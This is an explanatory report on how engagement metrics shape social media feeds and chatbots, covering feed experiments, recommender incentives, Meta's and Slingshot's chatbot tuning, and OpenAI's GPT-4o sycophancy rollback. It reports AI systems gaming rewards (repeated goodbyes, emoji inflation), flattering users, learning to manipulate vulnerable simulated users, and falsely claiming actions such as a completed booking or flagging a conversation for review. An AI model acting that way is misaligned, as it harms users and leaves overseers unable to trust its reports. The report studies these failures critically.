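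Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested a narrower change to the feed in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. In summer 2024, they recruited 1,256 X users and used a browser extension to rearrange their feeds. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four of them. Participants saw their normal feed for three days. For the next week, the extension moved flagged posts far down some participants' feeds and showed others more of them.

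People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group did, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of the long-term trend in American polarisation, though the margins of error were nearly as large as the effects. Time spent, likes and reposts did not change significantly.

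*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's ranked feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. Some had already been using the chronological feed, so the experiment could test the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

Turning the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25.2% of users switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions, even though that part of the experiment had three times as many people.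 Affective polarisation did not change when the algorithm was turned on or off.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the longest of these experiments. A browser extension gave 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit, for up to six months around the 2024 election. Among other changes, the alternatives moved constructive posts up, added reliable news or favoured posts likely to appeal to both parties. On average, they reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, including a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. People also reported slightly worse experiences with the alternative feeds.

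### Why the results differ

| Study | What changed | Effect on attitudes | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed to chronological | None significant | Large fall |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down | About 2 degrees warmer to the other party | None significant |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological feed to ranked | More conservative on policy and news | Rise |
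| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked feed to chronological | None significant | None significant |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings | Small fall in polarisation | Rise on X, fall on Facebook and Reddit |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each experiment changed. Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of their effects may cancel out. On Facebook, it showed people fewer uncivil posts but more political and untrustworthy ones. Piccardi and colleagues targeted only the posts they suspected of doing harm and cut people's exposure to them by 91%, so they had a better chance of finding an effect.

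The effect of a ranked feed also depends on which feed people used before. People who turned on X's algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and would still see those accounts in their feeds if they later turned it off. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is one reason the 2020 study found no effect, since most of its participants had used a ranked feed for years. But the people on X's chronological feed had chosen it, and they may have been easier to influence for some reason the researchers did not measure.

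The studies also measured different outcomes on different platforms. Views on a current news story are probably easier to change than feelings about a political party. X carried a lot of political content, and its algorithm favoured conservative posts in 2023, so the effects found there may not hold for Facebook in 2020 or even for X today.

None of these experiments could detect the harm that most worried Facebook's researchers, which was that publishers and parties were changing their posts to suit the ranking. When only a few thousand people get a different feed, publishers and parties keep writing for the feed everyone else sees. An experiment would have missed the Polish party's shift towards negative posts, because the shift affected users in every group. Small effects on individuals therefore don't rule out a larger effect on public debate, though they don't prove one.

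Companies have a strong reason to keep ranking their feeds, because people use their platforms much less without it. Demoting the most hostile posts, however, seems to reduce use only a little, and might even increase it on some platforms. A company can therefore compete for attention without keeping every harmful feature of its feed, but someone has to look for the harmless alternatives.

### Rewards for changing users

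What people see can change what they like, but the ranking formula treats their tastes as fixed. A system rewarded over a long period can get more reward by changing those tastes.

Suppose a feed shows one post a day for ten days. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on a gardening post and a 40% chance of clicking on an angry political one, but each angry post raises the chance of a click on the next angry post by five percentage points. A system that maximises today's clicks shows gardening every day and gets 5 clicks on average. A system that maximises clicks over all ten days shows angry posts instead and averages 6.25, because the chance of a click rises from 40% on the first day to 85% on the last. It gets slightly fewer clicks on the first two days and more later because it has changed the user. The system doesn't need to understand people to do this, as long as training reinforces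 whatever leads to more clicks.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that training only on immediate clicks can fail to avoid the problem. They call an incentive hidden if it exists but the training method gives the system no way to learn to follow it. Changing the method can then reveal the incentive, even if the metric stays the same.

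They tested this with a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but loses a full point in the next. A learner trained only on the current round should defect, and ordinary learners did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often began to cooperate, giving up immediate reward for a later gain.

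Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender in which seeing a topic makes simulated users more interested in it. Population-based training made the system's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The researchers had built some of this change into the simulation, and they found that the training method increased it. They tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between groups of users, so that no learner could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple game but not in the recommender.

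Ordinary product development may have a similar effect. If a company runs several versions of a feed for months and keeps the one with the best retention, it selects for long-term influence on users, even if it trained every version only to predict the next click. Shorter tests would weaken this selection, but they would also miss more of the harms that develop slowly.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that companies estimate such changes before they release a system. Their method trains a model on past behaviour to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. It compares these with baseline preferences, such as those the users would develop if they saw random posts. The penalty for a system is

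*D* = Σ (engagement given the changed preferences − engagement given the baseline preferences),

where both terms refer to the same posts and the sum runs over time. If the user in the ten-day example would otherwise have kept a 40% chance of clicking on angry posts, the penalty is 6.25 − 4 = 2.25 clicks, which is more than the 1.25 clicks the system gained by switching from gardening.

In their simulation, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement pushed users towards a single set of preferences. A short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. On the researchers' measure, the long-term system scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a system trained with the penalty. These figures depend on simulated users and on the choice of baseline. The penalty can also discourage good changes, such as discovering a love of chess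 through a feed.

Surveys might not catch the problem. A user who has come to enjoy angry posts may sincerely say they like them, so a company that replaced clicks with stated preferences could still reward the system for changing what people like.

How much this happens on real platforms is unknown. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube and Meta have worked on reinforcement learning for recommendations, so the conditions for the incentive are real, but they wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured the extent of manipulative influence. The closest real-world evidence is the X experiment, in which the algorithm changed whom people followed and some of their opinions. The experiment shows that a feed can change its users in ways that persist after its settings change, but not that the system learned to do so because it increased engagement, since the shift could be a side effect of promoting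 popular posts. To distinguish these explanations, a company would have to randomly assign users to versions of the same recommender that optimize for either short-term or long-term engagement, then track their preferences outside the platform. Outside researchers can't run this experiment because browser extensions let them rearrange a feed but not retrain the recommender.

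## Chatbots trained on users' reactions

A company that optimises a chatbot for users' reactions changes what the chatbot writes, whereas a social media feed can only select from posts that people have written. Two teams at Meta and one at a mental health company have published accounts of optimising chatbots in this way.

### Meta's engagement loop

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company developed the model behind these characters through 15 versions, starting from its own Llama 3.1. Seven versions came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it, the last in April 2025. The stated goal was to increase engagement. The team measured its breadth, which rises when people use the characters more often, and its depth, which is the average engagement among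 people who use them.

A company can't train a chatbot directly on these figures, because an A/B test gives one result for the whole model and doesn't show which replies were responsible. Meta therefore trained on substitutes for them, in a repeating cycle. Meta started with recent conversations, removed those that failed privacy and safety checks, dropped near-duplicates and adjusted the mix. For example, no character could supply more than 3% of the conversations, and at least 10% had to be opening exchanges, because first impressions matter.

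Trained annotators then picked the more engaging of two replies, and the team used these choices to train a reward model. If *r* is the score it gives a reply, its training minimises

−log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)),

where σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. If the reward model scores the chosen reply one point higher, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores that reply one point lower, the penalty is 1.31. The team also trained smaller models on users' behaviour, to predict whether someone would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

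Next, the team had several candidate models each write replies to real messages, and trained the new version of the chatbot to imitate the highest-scoring replies. Predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversations helped rank them. The team then used reinforcement learning, with the annotator-based score as the main reward. Finally, Meta ran a seven-day A/B test, typically giving the new version to 10% of users and the current one to another 10%. Conversations from each new version were used in the next cycle.

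Seven of the eight versions deployed after the launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Some of the gains came from changes that had little to do with wording. When Meta let the chatbot send pictures users hadn't asked for, breadth rose by a further 2.1%, although other improvements in the same version contributed.

Users probably welcomed much of this. In their conversations, the share of replies that wrongly refused a harmless request fell from over 20% to under 5%. The characters also became much better at following their creators' instructions. But Version 7 did worse at mathematics, which the training didn't target, scoring 50.5% on a standard test compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it came from. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60% over the whole project. Nie and colleagues count this as an improvement, though the measure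 can't separate encouragement from flattery.

A technical choice can shape a product without anyone intending it. To find difficult messages for training, developers often pick those whose replies get the lowest average scores. Meta's reward model gave lower scores in longer conversations, so this rule selected four times too many role-play and romantic messages. The team noticed and instead picked messages whose replies varied most in score. If nobody had checked, Meta would have trained its characters heavily on romance.

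### The failure of version 12

On users' conversations, the reward model rated version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time. Successful versions usually scored between 50% and 65%, so this score suggested that version 12 would be a great success. But in the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9% and breadth hardly changed. In a second comparison, on conversations from Meta's internal testers, the new version had won only 43.7% of the time, doing worse than the old one.

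Nie and colleagues conclude that training had led the chatbot to write replies that the reward model could no longer score reliably, as in the extremal form of Goodhart's law. The chatbot's emoji use also jumped around this time. Hiding all emojis from the reward model in a separate experiment did not fully solve that problem. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

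Meta then decided that the reward model's win rate for a new version should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. It also treated a large gap between the two comparisons as a warning. The next three versions raised engagement again. These rules are a sensible way to limit optimisation pressure, and other developers could easily copy them.

However, the ceiling protects the engagement target rather than users' welfare. The team derived it from which versions had raised engagement, so a version that made lonely people more dependent on their characters could stay under 65%, do well in the A/B test and count as a success. Meta's other safeguards, including safety classifiers, human review and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour before release, were designed to catch unsafe content. The main measures that Nie and colleagues list cover qualities of the replies, such as refusals, preachiness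 and formatting, and none covers how users are doing outside the app.

The team also decided not to use its predictions of users' behaviour as a direct reward. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and compliments are common, so a chatbot trained on thumbs-ups would learn to flatter. People rarely give one to a clarifying question, so the chatbot would also learn to answer at length when it should ask what the user meant.

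### Training on hearts

Another team at Meta had already trained versions of the Meta AI assistant to attract heart reactions, which users leave on about one message in a thousand (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). They write that the choice of a signal "often begins with 'vibes'", but they also checked whether hearts were correlated with retention. New users whose proportion of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This doesn't show that hearts bring people back, because someone who already enjoys chatbots may both leave hearts and return.

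The team trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. It seemed very accurate, as its average scores for ten earlier versions of the assistant had a correlation of 0.95 with their rates of hearts in live tests. But Meta had not optimised any of those versions directly for hearts, so this result couldn't show what would happen once it did.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions that differed only in how much weight hearts received, and gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

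| Version | Helpfulness weight | Safety weight | Heart weight | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the moderate and aggressive versions. The 28% rise in hearts was small in absolute terms, from 10 per 10,000 messages to about 13. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that this increase came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but their results contradict this.

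People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one. The aggressive version therefore learned to end conversations for no reason, with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

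This reward hack was easy to spot and probably bad for business, since a chatbot that keeps saying goodbye cuts conversations short. Meta therefore had good reason to fix it. A hack that kept people talking would be harder to recognise because it would look like a better product in the company's figures.

The reward model also caused less visible problems. It gave low scores to proper refusals, since few people send a heart to a chatbot that has turned them down, and it was poor at telling true statements from false ones. The team tried filtering out the data that penalised refusals, but saw little benefit and relied on the separate safety reward instead. They suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores highly for helpfulness. This would probably stop the repeated goodbyes, but it would protect only the qualities that the helpfulness model can detect.

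### A mental health chatbot tuned for return visits

Ash is a mental health support chatbot made by Slingshot AI. In *SAGE* (2026), Zhu, Smyth and colleagues report how the company tuned it for next-day retention, the share of users who come back the following day. The company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, but not the underlying model. In each cycle, AI agents looked for recurring faults in recent conversations and wrote new prompts. Clinical experts reviewed the prompts, and the company tested up to three of them on users for about 48 hours. It then adopted the prompt that raised retention most, unless it made safety violations or sycophancy worse.

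Over eight cycles, the measured gains compound to 29.4%. Much of this was luck, as in the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and Zhu and colleagues correct for it with

adjusted gain = *μ* + *b*(measured gain − *μ*), where *b* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²).

Here *μ* is the average effect of all the prompts they tested, *τ* is how much the true effects vary and *s* is the measurement error. A noisier test makes *b* smaller and moves the estimate closer to the average. In the last cycle, the measured gain was 6.53%, *μ* was 1.02% and *b* was 0.27, so the estimate is about 2.5%. The corrected total is 13.2%, with a 95% interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

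Whether a person returns the next day is an odd measure of mental health care, but Zhu and colleagues give three reasons for using it. First, the app records retention automatically, whereas clinical questionnaires burden users and many people stop filling them in. Second, Ash users who engage more also improve more on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. Third, no one can measure a lasting clinical effect unless enough people come back.

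The practical arguments are reasonable, but the second is weaker than it looks. People who are already recovering may find it easier to keep using the app. Even if use does help, that relationship was observed in ordinary use and may not hold for prompts selected because they bring people back. Next-day retention also doesn't distinguish people who left because they felt better from people who left because the advice was useless. Zhu and colleagues concede that they ultimately care about symptom change, and that it develops too slowly to test after every revision.

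The company did not keep a group of users on the original prompt, because its policy forbids leaving people on a version it strongly believes is worse. That policy clearly makes sense for a prompt known to be bad for patients, but much of the evidence against this one was that fewer people came back. Without a comparison group, it is hard to find out whether the tuned version treats depression any better.

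Unlike Meta's ceiling, Ash has a check on users' interests that can overrule the metric. In the fourth cycle, a prompt that encouraged brevity raised the share of sycophantic messages to 13.78%, compared with 2.72% for the existing prompt. The company rejected the new prompt even though its retention figure was acceptable. The sycophancy was apparently a side effect of encouraging shorter replies, and an A/B test of retention alone would have missed it.

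Another prompt, "Honest over agreeable", raised measured retention by 5.1%, or about 2.6% after correction. It was one of two winning prompts whose advantage was clear from a single test. Honesty and retention therefore don't always conflict, at least among people who use a chatbot for help with their mental health.

### Learning which users to manipulate

All these results are averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on feedback can produce such harm. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from users simulated by other language models.

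In one setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave it a thumbs-up for encouraging them. The model was safe at first, but it learned to encourage these users within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues then ran a more realistic test in which only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while still giving sound advice to almost everyone else.

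A calculation shows why training favours this. Suppose 980 of 1,000 users give a thumbs-up to sound advice 80% of the time and to harmful encouragement 10% of the time. The other 20 give a thumbs-up to sound advice 20% of the time and to harmful encouragement 90% of the time.

| What the chatbot does | Thumbs-ups from the 980 | Thumbs-ups from the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 784 | 4 | 788 |
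| Encourages everyone | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encourages only the 20 | 784 | 18 | 802 |

The chatbot scores highest when it treats the two groups differently. In an A/B test, the company would see approval rise by a little under 2%, and almost any random sample of conversations would look fine.

Standard tests also failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's. Mixing in conventional safety training barely reduced the harmful replies, even when it made up three-quarters of the data, but it improved the test scores. A company that relied on those scores could wrongly conclude that it had fixed the problem.

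In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The lying stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder for the filter to recognise as dishonest.

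Reading the model's written reasoning might not have helped either, because in the therapy setting that reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

The users in the experiment were simulated, and Williams and colleagues designed some of them to reward bad advice. The models were small and are now old, though larger ones, with up to 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly. The results therefore show what training can do if such users exist, but not how common such users are or whether today's chatbots target them.

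Evidence from real users has since supported the milder part of the argument. Meta's assistant learned to exploit a habit in how its users gave feedback, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. But Han and colleagues broke down their results by topic rather than by users' vulnerability, so their figures can't show whether the assistant targeted vulnerable users. To test for that, a company would have to compare the replies that dependent and independent users receive to similar messages. Williams and colleagues also recommend examining outputs on the kinds of conversation used in training, which only the developer can do.

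### Why ordinary users reward flattery

Feedback can also reward bad advice when users are not especially vulnerable. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models, including GPT-4o and several from the Llama 3 family, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models took the poster's side 51% of the time.

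The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that disapproved of their actions. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot were 25% more convinced they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply, and the effects were larger.

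People nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would come back to it. Many described it as objective or fair. Making the reply sound warmer or more mechanical did not change its effect on their judgement, and neither did telling them whether it came from a human or an AI.

Cheng and colleagues infer that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it encourages people to adopt their products and keep using them. If developers also train models on users' ratings, users' preference for sycophancy reinforces it. The study gives good evidence that people prefer sycophantic answers, even when those answers serve them worse. But it didn't measure whether they keep using the chatbots that give them. Participants stated their intentions straight after one conversation, and they may lose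 trust within months in a chatbot whose advice about a marriage or a job proves wrong.

The comparison may also exaggerate the conflict between honesty and popularity, because it had no neutral condition and the alternative to flattery was a chatbot that told people they were in the wrong. Ash's results with the "Honest over agreeable" prompt, which were based on actual visits, suggest that a company can make a chatbot less flattering and people will still return to it. That finding comes from one product, but it weakens the claim that the market will always select for flattery.

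### How subscriptions, usage fees and advertising reward engagement

How much a company gains from longer conversations depends on who pays for them. If each message costs two cents to produce, a user who sends 300 messages a month costs the company $6, and one who sends 900 costs it $18.

| Revenue model | Income | Profit from 300 messages | Profit from 900 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $20 a month | $14 | $2 |
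| Usage fee | 4 cents per message | $6 | $18 |
| Advertising | 3 cents per message | $3 | $9 |

These prices are invented, but the pattern follows from how each pricing model works. With a flat subscription, every extra message costs the company money and brings in no revenue. The company wants people to renew but ideally use the product little, so it has a reason to fix an assistant that rambles. It may still encourage a daily habit if habitual users are less likely to cancel.

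Companies that charge by usage earn more when customers use more, which can encourage long outputs and agents that take more steps than a task needs. But the customers are often developers and businesses, who see the bill and can compare suppliers, so a company that pads usage risks losing them. They also have little use for a chatbot that tries to befriend them.

A company funded by advertising also gains from more messages, as long as the ads around a message earn more than the message costs. Users pay nothing for an extra hour of conversation, so they have no bill to question. Advertisers also value knowing what people want, so the company has a reason to favour conversations that reveal it.

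Advertising in chatbots has grown quickly. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads below ChatGPT's answers for American users of the free version and the $8-a-month Go plan. Two days earlier, Google had said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Fortune, 2026). Six weeks into its pilot, OpenAI was earning advertising revenue at a rate of $100 million a year (Babu, 2026, *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue*). By the end of August the rate had reached $1 billion (OpenAI, 2026, *A milestone in expanding access to AI*). In October the programme covered 89 countries and 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

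OpenAI's $1 billion a year in advertising revenue comes to less than a dollar for each of its more than a billion weekly users, though many of them see no ads. By comparison, a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. OpenAI also earns money from subscriptions, business customers and usage fees, so advertising is only one of several pressures on its product. The Plus and Pro plans carry no ads, and people on the free version can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day.

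Advertisers can pay OpenAI for each view of an ad or for each valid click, according to the company's help page for advertisers. Paying by the view rewards the company for showing more ads, while paying by the click rewards it for showing them when someone is ready to buy. The system chooses ads partly from the context and intent of the current conversation and, if the user allows personalisation, from other activity in ChatGPT. Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that a language model interprets what the person wants over several turns and that advertisers compete in an auction.

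In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how users could trust a model trained to generate advertising revenue to put accuracy before profit. OpenAI runs the system that selects ads separately from the one that writes replies, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). This partly addresses the concern by making it harder for an advertiser to influence a particular answer.

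Keeping the advertising system separate from a chatbot's answers does not prevent ad revenue from influencing them more subtly, through product development. If a company tests two versions of a chatbot and prefers the one whose users stay longer and see more ads, revenue will affect the answers. This is an argument about incentives, not a finding about ChatGPT. OpenAI said in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but those figures covered only the first weeks and concerned people's reactions to the ads. To judge the subtler influence, outsiders would need to know which measures OpenAI uses to decide whether to release a new model, and how much weight it gives each one.

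## How usage figures outweighed warnings about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter people. OpenAI explained its decision to release the update in detail because it turned out to be a mistake. That explanation and later reporting from inside the company show unusually clearly what happened when usage figures conflicted with human testers' judgments.

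### From a new reward to a rollback

OpenAI usually develops many small changes to a model, tests them separately and then combines them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April changes included better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company already trained its models on a mixture of rewards for qualities such as correctness and safety. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

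Each change had looked beneficial on its own. Suppose training at first favours an honest answer over a flattering one by 0.20 points, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.08. Any one change would leave the honest answer 0.12 ahead, so testing them separately would reveal no problem, but all three together would put the flattering answer ahead by 0.04.

The thumbs-up reward was probably the easiest one to exploit. Lambert (2025) argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that a system trained on several rewards will increase whichever one is easiest to raise. Lambert also quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Someone who asks about their own business plan has a stake in whether it is good, unlike a hired rater.

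OpenAI began releasing the combined model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that it was calling them geniuses. OpenAI later said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

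### Why the checks did not stop the release

The model had gone through four kinds of check before its release.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Passed |
| Expert testing | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers found it slightly off |
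| A/B test | Thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, side-by-side preferences and usage | Favourable |

None of them measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's public guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release focused on people who wanted to do harm, rather than on people seeking advice about, for example, their marriage. OpenAI also admitted that it had not made deeply personal advice a primary focus.

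The A/B test had a different weakness because it counted thumbs-ups, which the company had just trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to flatter would do well in both the training and the test, so the favourable result was poor evidence that the training had gone well.

Only the expert testers noticed a problem, so OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because of a few people's subjective impressions. It released the model because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The company's control loop therefore failed mainly at the decision to release. Facebook had made a similar choice when it judged corrections to its ranking metric by their effect on that metric.

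In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement published a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better target, but it takes longer to measure and is still a proxy, since a person can be satisfied for months with a chatbot that is encouraging a delusion.

### What employees told the New York Times

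Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation from that November. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the chatbot, and that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered. By April 2025, the reporters write, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

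The details of the release decision come mostly from unnamed staff. Four employees said that one candidate, called HH internally, stood out in the A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. In its own account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things it tests but doesn't mention this result. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

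This last detail is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both could be true if the team discussed the problem informally and never recorded it as a test result. If the testers had only a vague feeling that something was wrong, OpenAI needed a better test, but if they had identified the problem by name, it needed a rule that let their judgement count against good figures.

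OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when the A/B results looked good. Its competitor Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

### The version OpenAI restored

ChatGPT was still sycophantic after the rollback. OpenAI went back to GG, an update from late March and one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding by going back further. The same model contained both the flattery and the abilities that customers valued, so OpenAI could not simply remove one and keep the other.

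Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, had his worst experience with ChatGPT in May, after the rollback. Over nearly a month, the chatbot convinced him that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcript of more than a million words and analysed it in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025).

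Adler ran the transcript through classifiers, automatic tools that label messages by type, which OpenAI had built with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and released publicly earlier that year. They labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that he was unique, Futurism reports. These figures would be more informative if compared with those for ordinary conversations, since a chatbot probably agrees with most people most of the time. The result shows that OpenAI had published a tool that could pick out this conversation, but not that the company saw these warnings and ignored them, because Adler ran the classifiers afterwards. According to Futurism, OpenAI had not said whether it was using them itself.

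Brooks also tried to report the problem. ChatGPT told him that it had alerted OpenAI and marked the conversation for human review, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not do either. When Brooks wrote to customer support about the psychological harm, the first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. The next one covered hallucinations and encouraged him to give bad answers a thumbs-down, the same kind of feedback that had helped cause the April failure.

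The company had not been looking for cases like his. In March, Altman had received strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no human had, and he had asked colleagues to look into them. But OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet check conversations for signs of distress.

Such cases also hardly affect the averages in an A/B test. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries put at 560,000 people. A test with 100,000 users would include about 70 of them. The estimate doesn't show how many of these people ChatGPT had harmed, since some would have been ill anyway.

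### Removing GPT-4o and bringing it back

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and more likely to challenge delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found that it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations.

OpenAI planned to remove GPT-4o at the same time. Users protested, and within days Altman said paying customers could keep it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that the company would decide when to retire the old model by watching how many people used it. Usage therefore helped determine both which model OpenAI released and how long it kept a model it had good reason to replace.

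In October, Turley made an urgent announcement to all staff that he called a "Code Orange", four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set several goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same month, Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and the company let customers choose a friendlier personality.

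OpenAI could have met its growth target without making ChatGPT less safe, by improving search or reducing errors. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company looks at return visits because they show ChatGPT is useful. But OpenAI already had reason to be careful with this measure. In a study it carried out with MIT, which included a month-long trial with 981 people, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused this, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more, but either way a rise in use is not good evidence that users are doing well.

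In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February, saying that 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates this at about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries refer to hundreds of millions of daily users, so the true number was probably higher. The percentage was low partly because OpenAI had limited the model to paying customers.

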